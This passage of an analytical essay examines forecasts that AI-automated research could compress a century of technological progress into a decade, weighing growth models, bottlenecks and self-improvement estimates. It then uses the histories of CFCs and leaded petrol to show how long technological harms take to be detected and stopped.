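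This estimate is a little low. A century of 4 percent growth multiplies the number of researchers by about 50, and the discoveries at the end of that century are just as hard to make in ten years. Using 50 instead of 29 raises the estimate to about 1,100. It rises to about 2,700 if research effort grows smoothly from its present level instead of jumping on the first day. Human researchers could not supply any of these increases, because at 4 percent a year their number grows by only about half in a decade.

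### Where the extra researchers would come from

The calculation begins at what MacAskill and Moorhouse call parity, when AI systems contribute as much to research as all human researchers combined. They expect parity within two decades and possibly much sooner. Until AI does a substantial share of research, even very fast growth in its contribution adds little to the total research effort. After parity, the total effort grows nearly as fast as AI's contribution.

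In early 2025, the cost of running a model of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year, and the computing power available for running models was growing about 2.5-fold a year. Together, these trends would let companies run 25 times as many copies each year as the year before. That is annual growth of 2,400 percent, 600 times the growth rate of the number of human researchers.

The conservative scenario assumes that training runs have stopped growing because there is not enough electricity, that better algorithms make AI 2.5 times as efficient each year, and that computing power for running models doubles each year. AI research effort then grows fivefold a year, or about ten-millionfold in a decade. A later passage gives the conservative figure as ten-billionfold, but this contradicts the paper's table, and the argument does not depend on the higher figure. In the aggressive scenario,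 where AI also speeds up its own improvement, effort grows 25-fold a year.

With fivefold growth in the equation, they find that technology becomes about 50 times as good in ten years. The same improvement would take more than 300 years at 1.25 percent a year. Their figure appears to come from updating the model once a year, since that method gives 49. If research effort grows continuously, the equation gives a factor of 33, or about 280 years of progress.

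The gap between ten million and 33 shows how strongly the model discounts extra research. Each further tenfold rise in effort adds only about 58 years of progress, so large errors in the forecast of AI effort have a limited effect on the result. If ten million is a thousand times too high, the model still gives about 126 years of progress in the decade.

Estimates from 2026 mostly suggest that inputs are growing at least as fast as the 2025 paper assumed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. Older studies estimated that algorithms improve about threefold a year, but a February 2026 estimate that includes every stage of building a model is tenfold. The computing power used for the largest training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, although public data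 since 2024 are scarce.

They also report that algorithms have improved by about 2.5 times a year for very large models but only 1.5 times for small ones, so some improvements may help only when training runs keep growing. The conservative scenario assumes the faster rate even though its training runs have stopped growing. At the slower rate, AI research effort would triple each year and grow 59,000-fold in a decade. The equation would then give about 165 years of progress, which is still more than a century.

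Today's computing power may already be enough for a huge AI workforce. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that OpenAI can generate about ten trillion tokens a day (tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write). In one set of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens on work that takes a person up to a day. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million researchers, with a plausible range of 2 million to 200 million. The world has about 10 million human researchers.

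This estimate assumes that AI of expert ability will cost no more to run than today's models, which are not yet experts at every part of the job. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 still fails at some debugging tasks that experienced OpenAI researchers can finish in hours or days.

### When extra researchers help less and less

Economists fitted the model to a period when research effort grew by about 4 percent a year, but the conservative scenario applies it to growth of 400 percent. With a fixed exponent of 0.75, every doubling of the workforce, from the first to the twentieth, speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7. Some economists think this factor is too low even for the first doubling, because part of what looks like duplicated work in the historical data comes from less able people entering research. Extra copies of an AI would not have that problem, but they could still run out of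 tasks that can be done in parallel.

In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse give an alternative that they credit to the economist Philip Trammell. In this version, the pace of progress depends on the logarithm of research effort, so each doubling of effort adds a fixed amount to the growth rate instead of multiplying it. The idea is that a growing workforce first takes on the tasks that many researchers can do in parallel, until almost all that remains is waiting for experiments that have to happen in order.

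They fit this curve to present conditions and leave out the fact that ideas get harder to find. A ten-millionfold rise in effort then produces growth of 19.6 percent a year. The footnote starts from a growth rate of 1.5 percent, so ten times that would be 15 percent. They concede that the case for a century in a decade "no longer seems clear", especially when ideas get harder to find.

The concession should be larger, because technology grows by 19.6 percent a year only at the end of the decade. If research effort rises steadily, growth averages about 10.6 percent a year over the decade, which amounts to 70 years of progress.

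They also consider a version with physical inputs, such as laboratories and equipment. They weight thought at 70 percent and physical inputs at 30 percent, because labour accounts for about 70 percent of research spending in the United States. The table shows how many years of ordinary progress would happen in ten years under each version, if AI effort grows at a steady rate and physical inputs stay constant.

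| Growth in AI research effort over ten years | Basic model | Fixed physical inputs | Logarithmic model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000-fold | 81 years | 46 years | 36 years |
| 10,000-fold | 126 years | 72 years | 44 years |
| 10 million-fold (conservative scenario) | 280 years | 171 years | 70 years |
| 100 trillion-fold (aggressive scenario) | 660 years | 430 years | 131 years |

The choice of curve affects the result more than the forecast of AI effort does. In the logarithmic model, even the aggressive scenario produces less progress than a 100,000-fold rise in effort produces in the basic model. No economy has multiplied its research workforce a thousandfold in ten years, so there is no historical evidence to show which curve is right at that scale. Even the lowest figure in the table is 36 years of progress in ten, which would be difficult for laws and institutions that already struggle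 with the present pace.

### When experiments set the pace

The version with fixed physical inputs optimistically assumes that researchers can always make up for a missing experiment by thinking harder, although with diminishing returns. The elasticity of substitution, which economists use to measure how easily one input can replace another, is 1 in that version. If the actual value is below 1, a shortage of one input can limit the whole process no matter how much there is of the other.

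Suppose thought and experiment have equal weights and an elasticity of 0.5. Let T be the amount of thought and E the amount of experiment, each starting at 1. Research output is then

1 ÷ (0.5/T + 0.5/E)

which also starts at 1. Ten times as much thought raises output to 1.8, and a hundred times as much raises it to 1.98. With unlimited thought, the first term disappears and output is exactly 2. All the AI researchers in the world could only double it.

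In the growth equation, doubling research output makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. If experiments also kept growing by 4 percent a year, a decade would bring about 15 years of progress, which would be welcome but far less than a century's worth.

The value of 0.5 is only an illustration, and nobody has a reliable figure for science as a whole. Cunningham and colleagues report that an attempt to measure the elasticity from price changes was inconclusive even for AI research, where thought means programming and experiments mean computing power.

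MacAskill and Moorhouse have several replies to the worry about bottlenecks. One is that overall progress is an average, so a century's worth could come from the fields that AI speeds up most, even if medicine stood still. But they acknowledge in a footnote that a field can become less important to the economy as it improves. American farming, the standard example, became vastly more productive after 1900 and now makes up less than 1 percent of the country's output, because people did not want proportionally more food. A thousandfold advance in mathematics might likewise raise the average only a little.

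They also expect AI to make each experiment more useful. It could spend the equivalent of millions of years of work choosing the best experiments and analysing the results, and it could replace some experiments with simulations or old data. Their best example is AlphaFold, which in one year predicted protein structures that they estimate would have taken 80 years to produce with laboratory methods.

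AlphaFold produced decades' worth of output at one stage of research, but later evidence suggests that it has so far changed the surrounding work much less. In *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, Hill and Stein (2026) found that scientists still determine protein structures by experiment at almost the same rate as before, and seem to use the predictions to help with those experiments. Basic research on proteins that had no known structure before AlphaFold rose by 15 to 40 percent relative to proteins that had one. There was no sign yet that early drug development had turned to the newly mapped proteins, though drug developers may need more time.

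The most important reply is that people would build more laboratories. If AI made experiments the scarce input, investors would have a strong reason to pay for them, and robots could eventually run them. In the example with an elasticity of 0.5 and unlimited thought, a century of progress in a decade would require the number of experiments to double every year.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think physical industry could grow that fast once robots make more robots. They calculate that a $100,000 robot could pay for itself in less than six months if it worked almost around the clock in place of someone earning $50,000 a year. They also give a slower example, in which automated factories take two years to copy themselves and three-quarters of them are used to build more factories. The stock of factories then grows about 16-fold in ten years. If experiments grew at the same rate, the decade would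 bring about 33 years of progress, and the forecast would depend more on how quickly people and robots can build than on AI's reasoning ability.

### AI that speeds up its own improvement

The conservative scenario does not depend on AI accelerating AI research. If AI does accelerate it, the supply of AI researchers could grow far faster. Chan and colleagues, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, reviewed the evidence for this in September 2026.

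The returns to research effort, r, is λ divided by β. It is roughly the number of times a technology doubles in quality when research effort doubles. For the economy as a whole, the values in the growth model give an r of 0.75 ÷ 2.4, or about 0.3. Doubling research effort therefore brings much less than a doubling of technology, and steady progress requires more and more researchers.

AI software differs because improving it can supply more researchers. If a program becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many copies of it. Once AI does all the research, doubling the quality of the software doubles the workforce that improves it. If r is above 1, that doubled workforce more than doubles the quality again, so each doubling arrives sooner than the last. If r is 1, doublings come at a steady pace. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer, and the burst of progress fades.

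Chan and colleagues take their estimates from a 2025 study of three areas of AI research, which found central values of r between 1.2 and 1.9. They average the study's results to get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, and then work out how quickly progress would accelerate:

- Each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^(1.40 − 1.01), or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes about 76 percent as long.
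- After about eight and a half doublings, the growth rate is ten times its original value.
- Software improvements alone now double the efficiency of training about every 4.5 months. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 76 percent as long as the one before, nine doublings take about 17 months.

At the end of those 17 months, a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

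The calculation is simple, but r is very uncertain. The 90 percent ranges for the three areas are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so only the last is entirely above 1. The data also come from years when computing power was growing quickly, so some of the progress that the study credits to researchers may have come from bigger computers. If so, the true r is lower. But most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after a model's main training, and including them could raise r.

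Even if r is high, a shortage of computing power could hold AI research back, though Chan and colleagues found mixed evidence on whether it would. Researchers test new ideas on small models, and if those tests must grow in step with the largest models, software improvements alone cannot produce an intelligence explosion. But if small tests can reliably predict what will work at large scale, this limit is much weaker.

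Training data may also run short, because text on the internet is growing too slowly to sustain even the present pace beyond 2028. In mathematics and programming, developers have partly avoided this problem by letting models generate attempts and learn from those a computer can check. Biology has few such checks.

Training time is another limit, though Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence about it. A large training run can take three months or more. If a year of progress at today's pace took five weeks, a three-month run would span about two and a half years of such progress, and the model would be out of date before training finished. Developers could shorten runs or keep improving one model without starting again, but nobody knows how far either method can go.

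### Why AI progress does not yet sustain itself

An r above 1 matters only if AI does essentially all the research, which it does not yet do. Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask whether today's partly automated loop is strong enough to keep accelerating by itself. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if it would continue with no growth in the number of human researchers or in computing power.

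The growth model measures AI's abilities on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI compiles from many tests. When algorithms become about 2.7 times as efficient, an AI system's score rises by about 6.5 points. The growth model assumes that a given percentage increase in research effort improves algorithmic efficiency by the same percentage, because both were roughly tripling each year in the data used. To complete the feedback loop, a 6.5-point rise must make AI research about 2.7 times as productive, a gain of roughly 15 percent per point.

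Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure at no more than about 9 percent per index point. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff said that Claude, the company's AI, made them about four times as productive. The company's models gained 16 points on the index between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point. Productivity would have had to rise more than ninefold to reach the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues consider even fourfold very likely an overestimate, because people judge their own productivity badly and writing code is only part of research.

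The threshold is uncertain too. If algorithms now improve tenfold a year, as the 2026 estimate suggests, and research effort still only triples, the threshold falls to about 7 percent and the loop may already be strong enough. But research effort is probably growing faster as well. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run AI coding tools had grown 100-fold in six months. The companies have not published how they divide their research spending among staff, experiments and AI labour, so outsiders cannot tell which effect is larger.

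The test itself is therefore the useful result, and outsiders could repeat it with better data. The productivity figure is probably rising, since recent models help researchers far more than early ones did. Anthropic reports that the share of its research and development done by AI with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. If each new point on the index adds more to productivity than the one before, the loop could cross the threshold soon.

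It could also produce only a short burst. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a training process that depends on two kinds of algorithm, only one of which AI can improve. If each uses half the computing power, perfecting one can reduce the total by at most half. The arithmetic is the same as in the example of thought and experiment, but here the bottleneck is within AI research itself.

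### From faster AI to faster technology

Even if the loop starts to sustain itself, other technologies would not necessarily speed up with it. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, which help AI improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. The loop needs only narrow abilities, so an AI could become extraordinarily good at making models train faster, a task where a computer can check each attempt within minutes, and remain mediocre at running a chemical plant.

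They think AI's narrow abilities are more likely to accelerate in the near term than its broad ones. They expect this to happen first in programming, games, mathematics, and computational work on chemicals and materials, with slower progress in less tidy fields. Narrow gains could still spread to other fields. For example, an AI searching for better algorithms might find a way for models to learn new tasks from very few examples, which would help in almost every field.

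Chan and colleagues go further and concede that even AI with superhuman abilities across the board might not speed up technology very much, because scientists would still need time to run experiments, companies would have to set up supplies of specialised materials, and regulators would have to approve the results. They still think an intelligence explosion is a serious possibility and want governments to prepare for one.

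The growth model of MacAskill and Moorhouse treats these delays as part of a single average for the whole economy. That average comes from a century in which thinking and physical work grew more or less together. If AI multiplied only one of them, the average would be a poor guide.

### More papers without more progress

In *Could AI slow science?* (July 2025), the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argued that AI might increase the amount of research without increasing progress. The number of scientific papers published each year rose 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, but progress, as far as anyone can measure it, stayed constant or slowed. They compare speeding up research to adding lanes to a motorway when the delay is at the toll booth.

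Every available method of measuring progress has flaws. In one survey, scientists judged Nobel-winning discoveries from later decades about as important as those from earlier ones, although far more people were doing research by then. Another study found that in 1970, 90 percent of prize-winning work had appeared within the previous 20 years, but by 2015 the figure was 50 percent. This could mean that great discoveries have become rarer or that committees take longer to recognise them.

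The growth model already includes much of this slowdown. Its β of 2.4 reflects that each researcher now contributes less to productivity than in the past. The model is based on researchers and productivity, not papers, so a 500-fold rise in papers does not contradict it.

The growth model assumes that research has slowed because the remaining ideas are harder to find. Narayanan and Kapoor think this is at best part of the explanation, because new tools and new fields keep making discoveries easy. They put more weight on how science works. Scientists can read only so many papers, so when more are published, they concentrate on work that is already famous, and a new idea is less likely to get noticed. Universities also reward researchers for publishing often, which discourages risky projects that might take years. If the number of papers is causing the slowdown, many more AI-written papers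 would make it worse.

AI could also spread mistakes. Misuse of machine learning has reportedly led to errors in more than 600 papers across 30 fields, and one review of over 400 papers on diagnosing COVID-19 with AI found that none had produced a clinically useful tool. Such errors often go uncorrected for years because scientists gain little by fixing them.

These are good objections to giving today's scientists more tools for writing papers. They are less convincing against the millions of AI researchers in the growth model, who could read every paper in a field and repeat its calculations. But at least for a time, people would still choose which projects to fund and which results to trust, and their attention would be scarcer than ever.

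Studies of AI's effect on science so far support part of the objection. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 2.1 million preprints, papers posted before formal review. Researchers who began using language models to draft their work produced 24 to 89 percent more papers, depending on their field and background. Complex writing used to be a sign of a better paper, but among papers written with AI it was a sign of a worse one. Editors and readers therefore have more papers to judge and have lost a quick, rough way to judge their quality.

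*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) examines 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences and covers both older and recent kinds of AI. According to the University of Chicago's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities*, scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as other scientists and received nearly five times as many citations. Some of this difference may exist because ambitious or well-funded scientists were more likely to adopt AI. Across science as a whole, AI use was associated with a 4.6 percent narrower range of topics and 22 percent less engagement between scientists.

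The fall in topics is small, but Hao and colleagues plausibly attribute it to AI drawing researchers towards subjects with plenty of data. AlphaFold, by contrast, encouraged biologists to study neglected proteins by supplying structures for proteins that had none. AI trained on existing data may therefore narrow science when people use it to extract more from a popular subject, but broaden it when it supplies missing information about neglected ones.

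A narrower range of topics would matter most if it made new theories less likely. Besides Farr's cholera records, Asimov Press gives the example of James Clerk Maxwell, who replaced several separate laws with a simpler theory of electromagnetism that led to radio. An AI trained on the measurements of the time could have predicted further ones perfectly and still missed the theory. The growth model cannot represent this loss because it treats all research effort as the same.

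### What economists and executives expect

Most forecasts of AI's effect on the economy are far below anything in the growth model. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine out of ten of whom said AI had not changed productivity or employment at their firms over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years, or less than half a percent a year. A century of progress in a decade would require about 12.5 percent a year.

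The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would raise total factor productivity by at most about 0.7 percent over ten years. A compressed century would raise it by about 250 percent. But Acemoglu counted only what firms would save by using AI for existing tasks. He left out changes to how science is done because he thought large advances there were unlikely within the decade. Charles Jones, another economist, takes that possibility more seriously. He thinks that if machines can produce ideas by themselves, the number of human researchers may no longer limit growth, which could then speed up sharply.

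The two economists therefore disagree mainly about whether AI will do research, and the low forecasts are weak evidence about what would happen if it did. The executives' answers cover only the years to about 2029, whereas the decade that MacAskill and Moorhouse describe begins when AI contributes as much to research as people do. An economy could grow as the executives expect for three years and enter that decade soon afterwards.

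## Ozone-destroying chemicals: how long a side effect took to be found and stopped

The growth model measures how much technology improves but leaves out any harm it does. History is a better guide to that harm, and one of the best-documented cases is chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. For much of the twentieth century they worked very well as refrigerants and spray-can propellants, but they also destroyed ozone high in the atmosphere, which nobody suspected until CFCs were in use worldwide.

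### From safe refrigerators to a treaty

Early refrigerators used gases such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, which could poison a household if they leaked. In 1928 Thomas Midgley and his colleagues at General Motors found that a CFC could replace them without being toxic or flammable. Midgley demonstrated this to the American Chemical Society in 1930 by breathing in the gas and blowing out a candle with it. According to Visionlearning's *Scientific Research*, the CFC, sold as Freon, had 15 percent of the refrigerant market by 1938. DuPont then found that it also worked well in spray cans, and by 1968 annual sales of CFC-powered cans had reached 2.3 billion.

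In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock detected CFCs in the air far from any factory. He thought they would be useful for tracing winds, and he wrote in 1973 that they posed no conceivable hazard. Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, investigated where the gases eventually went. In June 1974 they reported that CFCs rise into the stratosphere, break apart and destroy ozone.

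Governments responded in stages. *Ozone and CFC's*, a chronology from the University of Leicester, records that the United States banned CFCs as spray-can propellants in 1978 and that the European Community agreed on voluntary limits in 1979. The United Nations began work on a treaty in 1981. In March 1985, 20 countries signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to research and cooperation but not to cutting CFCs.

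Two months later, scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over their Halley station was thinning sharply every spring. NASA's *Ozone Hole Reaches Its 2026 Maximum* (2026) shows that the lowest satellite reading of the year fell from 194 Dobson units in 1979 to 124 in 1985 and 73 in 1994. One hundred Dobson units correspond to a layer of pure ozone one millimetre thick at ground-level pressure.

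In September 1987 governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which at first required industrial countries only to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. They signed before scientists had settled what caused the Antarctic hole. The treaty was easy to correct, as Collingridge thought such rules should be. As the evidence improved, governments tightened it, and industrial countries agreed to stop making CFCs by 1996.

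The warning came 46 years after the invention, and the treaty 13 years after that. Recovery is much slower. The Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty, says that countries have phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances, but the chemicals already in the air last for decades. The World Meteorological Organization reports in *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* that their concentration over Antarctica peaked around 2000 and has since fallen only about a third of the way back to its level before the hole appeared. It cites a 2022 assessment that expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) gives a slightly later estimate for the Antarctic, the 2070s. If the 2066 date is right, recovery will have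 taken 79 years from the treaty, compared with the 59 years between the invention and the treaty.

### Why safety tests could not find the harm

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule. The ozone in the stratosphere absorbs ultraviolet light that would otherwise damage DNA and cause skin cancer. Near the ground, CFCs react with almost nothing, and rain does not wash them out. Over many years they drift upwards until they are above most of the ozone, where strong ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine atoms. Two reactions follow:

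Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

Chlorine destroys ozone through a pair of reactions. In the first, a chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule. In the second, it passes that oxygen to a free oxygen atom and can then react with more ozone. A single chlorine atom can therefore destroy many thousands of ozone molecules before some other reaction removes it.

CFCs passed toxicity and fire tests because they are so unreactive, which is also why they lasted long enough to reach the stratosphere. More thorough tests of the same kind would only have given more reassurance. Finding the harm required asking what eventually happens to a gas that nothing near the ground can destroy.

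The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, a 2001 collection of historical case studies, recommends treating persistence as a warning sign in itself. A regulator who followed this advice in 1930 might have asked for measurements of CFCs in the air without having thought of ozone, though no instrument was yet sensitive enough to make them.

In 1974 Molina and Rowland were right about the cause and general effect, but they did not predict the worst of the damage, the ozone hole over Antarctica. They calculated only reactions between gases, and acknowledged that scientists knew essentially nothing about how chlorine might react with particles in the stratosphere. Those reactions turned out to be crucial over Antarctica. NOAA (2026), the American government's ocean and atmosphere agency, explains that a ring of winds traps very cold air over the continent, clouds form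 in it, and chlorine reacts with the cloud particles in ways that allow it to destroy much more ozone.

### The same history at ten times the speed

In the United States, production of these chemicals grew by 8.7 percent a year in the decade before 1971. If world use had kept growing at that rate after the warning, it would have roughly tripled in the 13 years before the treaty. If ten years' growth had been packed into each of those years while scientists and diplomats kept their usual pace, annual use would have risen about 51,000-fold.

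No market could grow that much, since people want only so many refrigerators and cans of hairspray. A more realistic assumption is that demand levels off at ten times its 1974 level. It would reach that ceiling in about 28 years at the old rate of growth, and in less than three at ten times that rate. With the faster growth, people would use as much between the warning and the treaty as they would in 113 years at the 1974 level. At the old rate they would use 23 years' worth, so faster growth would still make total use almost five times as high.

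The real figure was lower than either, because production stopped growing after 1974 and in 1987 was still close to its 1974 level. The American ban on CFC sprays helped, as did shoppers who had read about ozone and bought something else, so the warning had some effect long before there was a treaty. In the faster market, it would have had less time to limit growth. The American ban came four years after the warning, and demand would have reached its ceiling a year before the ban.

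CFC use took 46 years to reach its level at the time of the 1974 warning. At ten times the speed, it would have reached that level in 1932. The atmosphere in 1974 actually held about five years of production at that year's rate. If use had stayed at that rate from 1932 onwards and the warning had still come in 1974, the atmosphere would have held between 26 and 36 years' worth, based on Molina and Rowland's estimate that the gases last 40 to 150 years. The damage might have become obvious before 1974, but a hole over Antarctica could have gone unnoticed until the late 1950s, when the British began measuring ozone at Halley.

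Paul Crutzen, who shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Molina and Rowland, concluded in his Nobel lecture that humanity had been extremely lucky. Bromine destroys ozone far more efficiently than the chlorine in CFCs. If industry had happened to develop bromine compounds instead, he said, the world could have had an ozone hole everywhere and in every season by the 1970s, probably before chemists knew enough to understand it.

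### If AI speeds up the science as well

The weakest part of this counterfactual is its assumption that science keeps its old pace. AI that can invent refrigerants ten times as fast should also be able to investigate them faster. Molina and Rowland needed some laboratory measurements of how CFCs absorb ultraviolet light, but most of their work was calculation, which an AI with the same data could have done very quickly. It could also have run such calculations routinely for every new chemical, rather than only when a researcher took an interest in one.

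AI might also have recognised the ozone hole in satellite data a year or two earlier. NASA's satellite had recorded the low ozone values over Antarctica, but its software had flagged them as suspect, and NASA's scientists were still checking them when the British team published.

If the CFC market had grown, and its harm been detected, ten times as fast, the 46 years before the warning would have shrunk to 4.6. If people had also used CFCs at ten times the historical annual rate, they would have used as much by then as they actually had by 1974. If annual use had instead risen through its historical levels in a tenth of the time, they would have used about a tenth as much. Either way, the market would have reached its 1974 size when the warning came. The 13 years of politics that followed would then have been the main problem, unless AI could have shortened those too.

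AI could shorten some of the delays in finding and stopping a side effect like ozone depletion. Chemists need time to find substitutes for a harmful chemical, and AI might find them sooner and also identify their problems. The hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) that replaced many CFCs do not harm the ozone layer, but they are powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments had to amend the Montreal Protocol to reduce them. Scientists had known since 1975 that CFCs warm the climate, so an AI comparing possible replacements would have had good reason to check whether they did too.

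But someone still has to build factories for the new chemicals, and a refrigerator can run for 15 years before its owner replaces it. A government could order people to scrap old machines early, but that would be expensive and lose it votes. Governments also have to agree with each other, and AI can draft a treaty more easily than it can persuade a country to sign. In November 2026, after almost four decades of cooperation, members of the Montreal Protocol discussed new stations to monitor the atmosphere, mostly in poorer countries. The Ozone Secretariat reports that they agreed the issue was important but made no decision, because they could not settle questions like how the host countries would operate the stations. Until the stations are built, even a very good AI won't have their measurements to analyse.

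AI also can't do much about how the atmosphere behaves. CFCs take years to reach the ozone layer, so, as Molina and Rowland pointed out, any damage would keep getting worse for some time after people noticed it. Mégie (2006) lists this delay between cause and effect among the ozone case's main lessons for more complicated environmental problems. Some of the harm to people comes even later, because skin cancer appears many years after exposure to ultraviolet light. The European Environment Agency expected the extra cases from ozone loss to peak around 2050, more than 60 years after the treaty, but thought the increase would be very small if countries kept to the controls.

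The weather also makes it hard to tell quickly whether a repair is working. WMO (2026) ranks the 2025 ozone hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, according to NOAA, because the winds around Antarctica were unusually strong. Neither year alone is strong evidence of the treaty's effect. NOAA's scientists estimate that the 2026 hole would have been one to two million square miles larger if ozone-destroying chemicals were still at their peak. Better models can make such estimates more precise, but researchers still need observations from many Antarctic springs to check them.

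### Leaded petrol: when people already knew

Before he worked on refrigerants, Midgley developed leaded petrol, another successful product with a serious side effect. In 1921 he found that adding tetraethyl lead to petrol stopped engines from knocking, and the fuel went on sale in Ohio in 1923. In this case the danger was no surprise, since doctors had known for centuries that lead was poisonous. In October 1924 five workers died after making the additive at a refinery in New Jersey, and dozens more fell ill.

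The US Surgeon General held a conference on the gasoline additive tetraethyl lead in May 1925. Several health scientists, including Alice Hamilton of Harvard and Yandell Henderson of Yale, opposed its use and warned that it could endanger the public as well as factory workers. An expert committee then examined 252 men in Ohio, mostly drivers and garage workers, and found no good grounds for a ban. The committee added that wider use might create hazards its short study could not detect, and asked for further research. Sales resumed in 1926. For the next four decades, much of that research came from scientists paid by the lead and car industries.

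American regulators began to cut the lead in petrol only in the 1970s, partly because it ruined the new catalytic converters that cleaned exhaust fumes. The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles from 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021, almost a century after the first deaths.

| | CFCs | Leaded petrol |
|---|---|---|
| Invention or discovery | 1928 | 1921 |
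| First serious public warning | 1974 | 1924–25 |
| First broad limits | 1987, by treaty | 1970s, in the United States |
| From invention to warning | 46 years | 3–4 years |
| From warning to limits | 13 years | About 50 years |

Most of the delay with CFCs came from ignorance, whereas the delay with lead came mostly from inaction, and a faster warning about lead would have saved at most three or four years. But ignorance and inaction are harder to separate than the table suggests. In 1925 nobody had measured what small amounts of lead do to children over many years, so the industry could truthfully say that the harm to the public was unproven. Herbert Needleman, an American child psychiatrist, did not publish his influential study linking lead in children's teeth to lower intelligence scores until 1979. AI could have analysed such data faster, but somebody would still have had to collect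 the teeth, and companies that profited from the uncertainty had no reason to pay for that.

Leaded petrol had been on sale for only two years when the 1925 conference met, and the government still let sales continue. If the fuel had spread ten times as fast, the country would by then have been full of cars designed for it, and the government would probably not have been stricter with a larger industry.

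### How typical these two cases are

*Late lessons from early warnings* contains 14 case studies, on subjects from fisheries to mad cow disease. Most of them resemble lead more than CFCs, because somebody raised the alarm years or decades before governments acted. The European Environment Agency reserves the word "ignorance" for cases in which nobody knew that a particular harm was possible. Its two examples are CFCs before 1974 and mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, before 1959. But a British factory inspector had reported in 1898 that asbestos dust was injuring workers, and people ignored that harm for decades before they discovered the link to mesothelioma. The collection also covers MTBE, an additive that oil companies used to replace lead and that later contaminated groundwater.

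The agency chose these cases for their lessons about warnings that led to no action or came too late, so they cannot be used to estimate how often new technologies do serious harm. A harmless chemical, or a problem that somebody fixed within a year, would not get a chapter, so an average delay calculated from these cases would probably be too high.

Mistaken warnings are also easy to leave out. In 1970 and 1971, before anyone suspected CFCs, scientists worried that large fleets of supersonic airliners would damage the ozone layer. Airlines never bought more than a few, so nobody found out what a large fleet would have done. In the second volume of *Late lessons*, published in 2013, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 warnings that critics of regulation had called false alarms and concluded that only four were. That suggests false alarms are rarer than the critics claim, but it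 does not show how often warnings are right, because the sample came from the critics' lists rather than from all warnings.

The CFC case is famous for how the harm was stopped as well as for the harm itself, so the 13 years from warning to treaty may be unusually short. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and DuPont, the largest, publicly backed international limits in 1986. Spray-can makers had cheap alternatives. A harm that came from thousands of companies, or from something people could not easily replace, would probably take longer to stop.

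### The last century replayed in ten years

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* compresses the events of 1925 to 2025 into ten years, so that the Second World War lasts about seven months and the Cuban missile crisis 31 hours. The paper's replay leaves out CFCs, but on the same timescale, starting in 1925, Midgley's team would find its refrigerant that spring, Molina and Rowland would publish their warning in December 1929, and governments would sign the Montreal Protocol in April 1931.

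That leaves 16 months between the warning and the treaty. If the negotiators had also sped up tenfold, they could have done as much in that time as they did in 13 years. Likewise, if President Kennedy had sped up tenfold, he could have done as much in 20 minutes as in the three hours and twenty minutes he had in 1962.

The replay is frightening only if people act at their ordinary speed. If diplomats still need 13 years, a warning in December 1929 leads to a treaty in early 1943. The replay reaches the technology of 2025 at the end of 1934, so the world would go through the next half-century's inventions and then another eight years before agreeing to limit CFCs.

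This also means parts of the replay cannot happen as described. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's version, the United Nations, the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank, NATO and the forerunner of the European Union all appear in less than eight months. People had to negotiate each of these, so if people do not speed up, the war would still be short but the institutions after it would take years to set up.

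The missile crisis raises the same difficulty, because much of it was people holding meetings and writing letters. Faster technology would not have made Kennedy's advisers finish their arguments in 31 hours, but it could have forced them to stop arguing. Soviet crews were preparing missile sites in Cuba, and the Americans wanted to act before the missiles were ready to fire. If machines had prepared the sites in a tenth of the time, the advisers would have had a tenth as long to decide.

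## Mirror life: a danger identified before the technology existed

In December 2024, 38 scientists asked the world never to create mirror bacteria, which nobody yet knew how to make. Their warning came at a much earlier stage than the one about CFCs, which factories had already been making for decades.

### Left-handed and right-handed molecules

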